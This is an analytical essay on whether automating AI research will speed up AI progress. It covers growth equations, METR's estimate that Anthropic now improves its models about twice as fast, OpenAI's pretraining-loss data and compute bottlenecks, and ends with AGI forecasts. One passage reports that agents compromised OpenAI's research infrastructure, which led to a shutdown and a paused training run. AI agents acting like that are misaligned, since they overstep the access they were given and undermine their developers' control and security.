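Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out that AI improving AI isn't the only positive feedback loop. Such loops don't always accelerate. For example, faster computers help engineers design faster computers, yet chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades.

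Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with an imaginary company whose computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

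Suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The tipping point comes when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the one before, because the doubled workforce then writes them in the same amount of time.

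Economists use a more general version of this model. If *S* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

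Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in step with *S*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Substituting a multiple of *S* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to

*S*^(*λ* − *β*).

Growth therefore accelerates only when *λ* exceeds *β*. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. When *λ* is the larger, these times shrink in a geometric series, and if the first doubling takes a time *d*, all the doublings together take

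*d* / (1 − 2^(*β* − *λ*)).

The table works through two illustrative cases, each with a first doubling of six months.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 11% longer |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 45 months | 100 months |
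| All doublings together | about 7.5 years | no limit |

Software becomes infinitely good after 7.5 years in the faster case and never does in the slower one. In both cases, though, ten doublings make it about a thousand times better, which takes a little under four years in the faster case and a little over eight in the slower. If a thousandfold improvement is enough for superintelligence, whether growth accelerates affects when superintelligence arrives more than whether it does.

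### Why the doublings have to end

No real process can double infinitely many times in 7.5 years. Eth and Davidson give two reasons why progress on a fixed set of computers must eventually slow down. Only a finite number of programs can run on them, so one must be the best possible, and signals inside a chip have a maximum speed. Nobody knows how far above human ability the limit lies. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect it to be only slightly above, since humans are presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest that could exist.

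Growth may slow for other reasons long before that limit. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted a curve of this accelerating kind to two thousand years of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve had described a long stretch of history, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast because people were having fewer children, which the equation left out.

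Delays also prevent software from becoming infinitely good in a finite time. Li and colleagues added a fixed wait between making an improvement and using it in research, such as the time it takes to train a new model, and found that any wait, however short, was enough. Growth could still accelerate enormously. In their model, the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by a constant factor with each waiting period, which is much faster than exponential growth.

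When software progress runs out, better hardware could restart it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count the software loop as one of three feedback loops. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can deploy a better program almost immediately, whereas new chips usually depend on factories that take years to build.

### Forethought's estimates of the balance

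Researchers can't yet observe a fully automated laboratory, but they can estimate the balance between *λ* and *β* from past research by people. Eth and Davidson use the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson's figures for *r* come mostly from work by Epoch AI, which compared improvements in efficiency with the number of people doing the research.

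| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they aren't equally relevant. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the one for image recognition, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is based on a rough comparison with the number of programmers and computer science degrees in the United States. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. It includes upward adjustments for improvements that the studies left out, such as better agent software and entirely new capabilities, each of which they think might double the figure. These adjustments are more speculative than the estimates.

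Chan and colleagues use a later analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These estimates favour acceleration, but in two of the areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1, so a slowdown is also possible. Averaging the three areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. According to Li and colleagues, the same figures imply infinite progress after 19 months, which is a good reason not to take the projection's last few months literally.

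The estimate of *λ*, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate one another's work. A likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so *λ* includes some of the effect of the added computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it would make the estimate of *r* too high for a company with a fixed set of computers.

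Even if *r* is right, the speed also depends on *λ*. With *λ* at 0.6 and the same ratio, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the idealised total would be about 3.4 years instead of 19 months.

Another weakness is that the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently the model runs. Training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates in the past, but nobody has shown that extra research improves both equally.

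The seed argument doesn't strictly require acceleration. Eth and Davidson calculate what would happen if *r* were only 0.7 and the first doubling took a month. Each doubling would then take 35% longer than the one before, yet software would still get about 30 times better in the first year. If the automated researchers start near the level of the best people, they could far surpass it even as progress slows. This result depends heavily on the first doubling taking only a month, which assumes that a huge automated workforce has already made research several times faster than it is today. How much faster research has become so far, and how much computing power limits it, have to be measured.

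An explosion might also be hard to recognise while it is happening. Li and colleagues treat improvements as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and calculate how many an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. If each idea improves software by 10% and the exponents have Chan and colleagues' values, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 29 ideas for a 5% risk of error. By then software would be roughly 16 times better. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be, so real observers would probably need longer.

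### Whether the researcher can be narrow

The research route needs very strong coding, reasoning and tool use, the reliability to carry out long projects, research taste, and some way to keep learning from earlier experiments. It needs little vision beyond reading graphs and diagrams, and hardly any contact with the physical world until the work turns to chips. This is a much shorter list than superintelligence itself requires, so a lot depends on whether an AI can be superhuman at AI research while mediocre elsewhere.

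Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. AI research, like those fields, is digital and full of measurements. The AI Futures Project's model also allows for such a gap, since it treats the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI as separate milestones. On this view, automated researchers can start out narrow and develop the other abilities later.

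The opposing view is that AI research is a broad job once you include everything that AI companies do. Someone has to decide which abilities a new model should have, obtain practice material from lawyers and doctors, judge whether the model's answers are good, and manage thousands of experiments. Eth and Davidson's definition of full automation reflects this breadth by requiring AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading company. An AI that could do all of those jobs would already be fairly general. Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI will make people obsolete in other work soon after it has taken over AI research entirely.

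The growth equation can't settle the matter because *S* measures only how much software helps AI research. Eth and Davidson count software as twice as good when it helps that research as much as running twice as many copies would. *S* could therefore double ten times without the system learning anything about law. Acceleration in *S* supports the fifth premise only for AI research, so the argument depends on the fourth premise for other fields.

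Both views are partly right, because they concern different parts of the research. A narrow researcher could probably find better learning algorithms without knowing any law or medicine. But Reed's objection about the lack of practice and feedback would apply if it tried to make a model excellent in those fields. If a company's automated researchers lacked the necessary judgement, the company could still pay lawyers and doctors to supply it, as companies do now, but progress in those fields would then be limited by how fast those people could work.

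## How fast AI research is being automated and what limits it

The argument's last step is that AI surpasses the best humans before scarce computing power, slow experiments or increasingly hard problems stop its progress. AI companies now delegate much of their research to their own models, so outsiders can begin to see how strong those limits are. The published figures measure very different things. A company could automate most of its research tasks and still progress slowly if the remaining tasks take up most of the time.

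### What the companies count

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Because the 26% is a share of work, research could have sped up by much more or much less than that, depending on whether Claude led the parts that were holding up the rest.

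Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A securities filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, and no other measurement suggests that research at Anthropic sped up by that much.

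OpenAI counts finished tasks, which measures automation more directly. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Researchers decide what to delegate, so the 46% leaves out work they thought too hard for an agent. They also delegate harder work as agents improve, so the rise from 23% may understate the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, used an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded and excluded the uncertain cases. It found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

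According to the same report, by mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high. The first figure measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full day to it. The number of experiments would have risen even without agents, because more computing power had become available. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

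### METR's estimate of the pace

METR, which developed the time horizon measurements, also tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

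The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

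Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The acceleration may partly be a one-off jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with progress equally fast before and after. Unreleased models rule that out because they continue the faster trend. But a LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also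 fits quite well. If so, the acceleration that matters for the seed argument is smaller than METR's headline figure, because a one-off jump can't compound.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This claim is crucial and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help competitors. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three out of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, a change that came from a new way of training rather than from automated researchers. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos's results might come from an unusually large increase in training computation. METR is confident that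 faster growth in computation does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

The guess is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, METR accepted no payment, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Second, Anthropic's private estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

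Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI causes 80% of a twofold acceleration, it contributes a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

A second measurement is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it.

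Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give a model the words "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next. Do this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen. If *p*(*i*) is the probability of the correct token at position *i* and there are *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*(1) + ln *p*(2) + … + ln *p*(*N*)].

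OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

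This doesn't mean that research became seven times faster, since the old rate was low partly because OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

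A simpler explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI cleared a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bend in the curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as the combined result of two years of research. By this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime. That would produce a steep fall without any help from AI, and the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone.

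Part of the pattern could also be an artefact. The held-out text is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction for this change, early progress would look slower than it was. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the things developers adjust, and adding code would reduce loss on a test made of code without making the model better at much else. Loss is therefore good evidence that pretraining still produces gains, but weak evidence about who or what is responsible for them.

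### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's engineers produce tens of times as much code, and its models improve about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the whole, explains much of the difference. If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6.

Making coding instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, because coding takes up only 6% of the remaining time after the tenfold improvement.

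Ordinary software companies show the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% figure meant that coding had become 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law would give a 30% rise in releases when coding was about 36% of the work of producing one. That is close to the example above, though this may be a coincidence, because programmers might also be writing more code for each release. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is arguably a bigger problem for the seed argument, because it suggests that few people wanted some of the extra software. A research company could likewise run many more experiments that teach it very little.

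METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has already passed the 1.7-fold limit on the speedup from faster coding alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are well above 1.7, so either AI must be speeding up more than the coding, or coding must have taken up much more than 40% of the time.

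OpenAI's records point towards the first explanation. Its researchers now use agents for more kinds of work, and much more often for technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Those hours were part of the 60% that faster coding would not have affected. OpenAI still expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

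### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test new training methods, and the tests use the same scarce chips as training itself. How much this limits an automated laboratory depends on how far better or more plentiful labour can substitute for computing power. Researchers who think for longer before each experiment might need fewer experiments, but more thought can't replace a large training run if that is the only way to tell whether an idea is good.

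Economists describe this with a formula. If *L* is labour, *K* is computing power for experiments and the two matter equally at the start, then

research speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

and the elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is above 1, labour can replace computing power without limit. When it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling however much labour there is. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows what happens if labour grows while computing power stays the same.

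| Elasticity *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

A million automated researchers could transform AI research if the top row is right, but would barely double its speed if the bottom row is. The best-known attempt to estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu (2025), used data on spending and staff at leading AI companies and got two conflicting answers. In its baseline model, labour and computing power substituted for each other easily. In a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest current models, labour and computing power hardly substituted for each other at all.

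The second model is more pessimistic because in it the size of a useful experiment keeps growing. If a company gets ten times as many chips but its leading AI model also needs ten times as much computation, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. Which model is right depends on how often the results of small experiments hold at full size, and only the companies have good data on that.

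Cotra's calculation uses the second row of the table, where labour has to rise with the square of the speed-up. Making software research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. This is equivalent to each researcher having ten days to work for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

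Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports have been unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they were faster. Those tools are long out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that later ones do speed programmers up. It also warns that the trial method no longer works well, because some programmers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone probably more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers could do. Estimates of the effect on labour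 therefore range from a little over twofold to about twelvefold.

If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the bottom row of the table is probably wrong. Even counting only the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, software would have to be improving 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast as before, and the row allows at most 2. At METR's low end of 1.3, the row could still be right. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) similarly concludes that the evidence counts against the most extreme view of the computing bottleneck but doesn't test the moderate views, in which progress might reach several times today's speed and then stall.

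Davidson adds that some improvements may appear or pay off only in larger models. An automated laboratory with a fixed set of computers would never discover them, however good its researchers were. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming year, which is slight evidence against this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Safety measures can also limit how companies use their computers. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips used for models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

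### Research taste

Few of these measurements cover the choice of what to investigate. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The people were mostly ordinary customers, not AI researchers, but the division of labour is the same.

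This division matters a lot if a company's progress depends on a few people's judgement. Senior researchers decide which large experiments to run, learn from the results, and choose the next ones. Agents can build each experiment faster and suggest more candidates, but that only helps if the candidates are good or chips are available. Work at such a company would feel much busier, but its research wouldn't progress much faster.

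Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but friction reduces the gains from each round of improvement. In his view, agents can automate only a narrow part of the research, adding more of them brings diminishing returns, and people will still argue over who gets computing power. He therefore expects AI research to get steadily faster, but not for the gains to compound enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

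The best reply is that AI's research taste is improving too. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Researchers spend much of their day making such choices, so this is progress on part of the problem, but choosing which project to work on is harder.

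The friction Lambert describes evidently did not prevent Anthropic's models from improving faster. It could still prevent the acceleration from growing, but one year of data is too little to tell. The 2026 measurements give less reason to doubt research taste as a limit than any of the other limits, mainly because hardly any of them measure it.

### Harder problems

In September 2026 the technologist and writer Ramez Naam published an article titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* It was a fair question, because AI was writing a lot of code by then, yet AI companies publicly claimed only modest increases in the speed of progress. Naam has long doubted that a smarter machine would rapidly build a still smarter one, because each gain in intelligence may be much harder to achieve than the last.

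Even a fixed speedup in AI research gets harder to maintain as the research itself gets harder. Suppose that each year's worth of progress, at the old rate, takes 50% more effort than the one before, and that companies used to keep up by expanding their research staff by 50% a year. If progress doubles in speed, they make two years' worth of progress in one, so the effort required rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year while the human staff still grows by a factor of 1.5. AI's contribution then has to grow by 50% a year just to keep progress at the new speed, and faster than that to increase it.

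The obvious reply is that AI's contribution is growing much faster than that. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. These figures are not directly comparable to labour, but they make it plausible that AI has so far outpaced the rising difficulty of research. Davidson also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from improvements being easier to find than expected, which would be evidence against Naam. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, though, people had already found these easy improvements and OpenAI had yet to use them, so they will be harder to replace.

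The early stages of a feedback loop, even one that led to an explosion, would look much like what METR found. Progress at 1.7 or 2 times the old speed feels like an unusually good year. Under the growth equation in the previous section, the acceleration could continue from there or fade, and the two would be hard to tell apart this early.

### Automating only one kind of research

AI research could also become fully automatic without leading to general intelligence. Suppose Richard Sutton is right that language models can't become generally intelligent, however much anyone improves them. Improving them still mostly involves adjusting the training data, writing faster code for chips, building practice environments and comparing many versions of a model. Nearly all of this work gives quick numerical feedback, so present methods might automate it completely. The models would then improve faster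 and faster, but only up to a limit below general intelligence.

AlphaZero improved itself until it was far better than any person at board games, but more self-improvement would never have taught it to write a letter.

The measurements so far can't show whether the models are approaching general intelligence or only the best possible language model. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's loss record covers the prediction of code. Both would look the same in either case.

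Progress in mathematics is the best evidence that models could automate much of AI research. A new learning algorithm is partly a mathematical idea, and models have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. However, a computer can check a proof at once, whereas a new approach to learning may do worse than the old one at first, as Khurram Javed argues. An automated researcher rewarded for benchmark gains would probably abandon such an approach early.

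A company could address this by telling some of its automated researchers to ignore benchmarks and pursue unfashionable ideas. If it had the equivalent of millions of researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, even 1% of them would outnumber the people now working on alternatives to language models. These automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, and their managers would have to keep paying for work that showed no results for a long time. Producing a model that learns lastingly from a single correction would be a better test of automated researchers than another year of rising benchmark scores, because present methods are so bad at that.

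## What forecasters now expect

A year of measurements can't show where automated research leads, so anyone who wants an answer now has to rely partly on forecasts, and a forecast is only as clear as its definition of the event. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made much the same claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so nobody can show that they were wrong. Before anyone can forecast such a claim, somebody has to replace it with conditions that outsiders can check, and choose who will rule on doubtful cases.

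### Four tests for a "weakly general" AI

The forecasting site Metaculus did this in January 2020, when it asked for the date on which somebody would devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the original wording. One system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass for human in typed conversation;
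- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the solver works out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

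The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, which stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs. A demonstration settles the question, and so does a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the vote comes later. Metaculus has since dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data, a limit that would be hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

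The four tests don't cover coding, tool use, lasting learning, reliability over a long job, or judgement in work that has no checkable answer. A system could therefore pass all four and still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The list can also be too strict, because a system has to pass every test on it. A model that proves famous theorems would not count if it couldn't pass for human in conversation. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model to pretend to be a person, so the date depends partly on whether any of them try.

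Between July and October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median was late September 2027 in October 2025, moved nine months later to Metaculus's figure of 23 June 2028 around mid-2026, and then moved back. That is a large change for a date that was only about two years away.

Metaculus also has a stricter question. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, its conditions include general robotic ability and a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine. The median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030. The robotics requirement may account for some of the extra three years.

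### From weak AGI to superintelligence

In December 2021 the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked, in the companion question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, how long it would take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. By the second half of 2026, 357 people had answered, with a median of 28.1 months, down from 32.6 months a year earlier. The middle half of the probability runs from about eight months to almost ten years.

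For questions of this kind, Metaculus has defined superintelligent AI as AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best people could, or can learn to within seven days. The examples include professional sport and cooking, and research worthy of a Nobel prize. This definition is stricter than most because the AI must be able to build capable robots, but looser because it only has to equal the best people.

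Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stricter kind of general AI. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a superintelligence that can do everything people do would also have general robotic ability. One reason for the inconsistency is that far fewer people answered the companion question. Another is that medians don't simply add up. When delays can run much further above the median than below it, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the medians. The question also stays open until 2150, so forecasters have little reason to expect that anyone will ever score them on it.

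### What surveys and panels find

Changing the wording of a survey question can move the answers by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording.

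The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from April and May 2026. The panel defines its event more carefully, taking AGI to mean a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

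The median expert put that chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, though multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

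These dates are late partly because the standard is high. AGI has not arrived if there is a single occupation AI can't do, or if its price is too high. Panellists who expect their colleagues to be slow to concede that AGI has arrived should also give later dates than those who consider only the technology. But the panel has been cautious on a narrower question too. It expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, and a model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts had.

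The same survey asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, and superforecasters 8.5%. Widely used superintelligence would surely belong at level 10, so the answers suggest most panellists don't expect it by 2040. They may have changed their minds since the spring, but the next wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, asked about catastrophes instead.

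### The gap between automated coding and superintelligence

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. The other 40% covers slower progress and the possibility that progress stalls.

The group's simulation, with Lifland's settings, had produced 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure so much because the simulation ignores the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software does, but three years might be enough for them to sustain an intelligence explosion that would otherwise stall. He also thought a company with an enormous automated workforce could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

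Most of the uncertainty in the simulation comes from research taste. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before. The group calculates *b* from three estimates: how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective computing power grows, and how quickly good ideas run out. In the median simulation *b* is 1.2, so progress from taste alone slows down. In 38% of simulations *b* is below 1, so progress speeds up, and in 17% *b* is below 0.7.

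If the first doubling takes three months, then ten doublings take

3 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*⁹) months,

which is six and a half years when *b* is 1.2 and under ten months when *b* is 0.7. Growth in computing power would shorten both. Nobody has measured AI's research taste over many years, so the group inferred its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks.

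Forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive depend on a different guess, about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Lifland's median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

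### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR wrote the simpler model in February 2026 to see whether the conclusions survived without the complications. It has eight adjustable numbers, while the AI Futures Model has 33, and doesn't use time horizons at all. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/*X*)^*v*),

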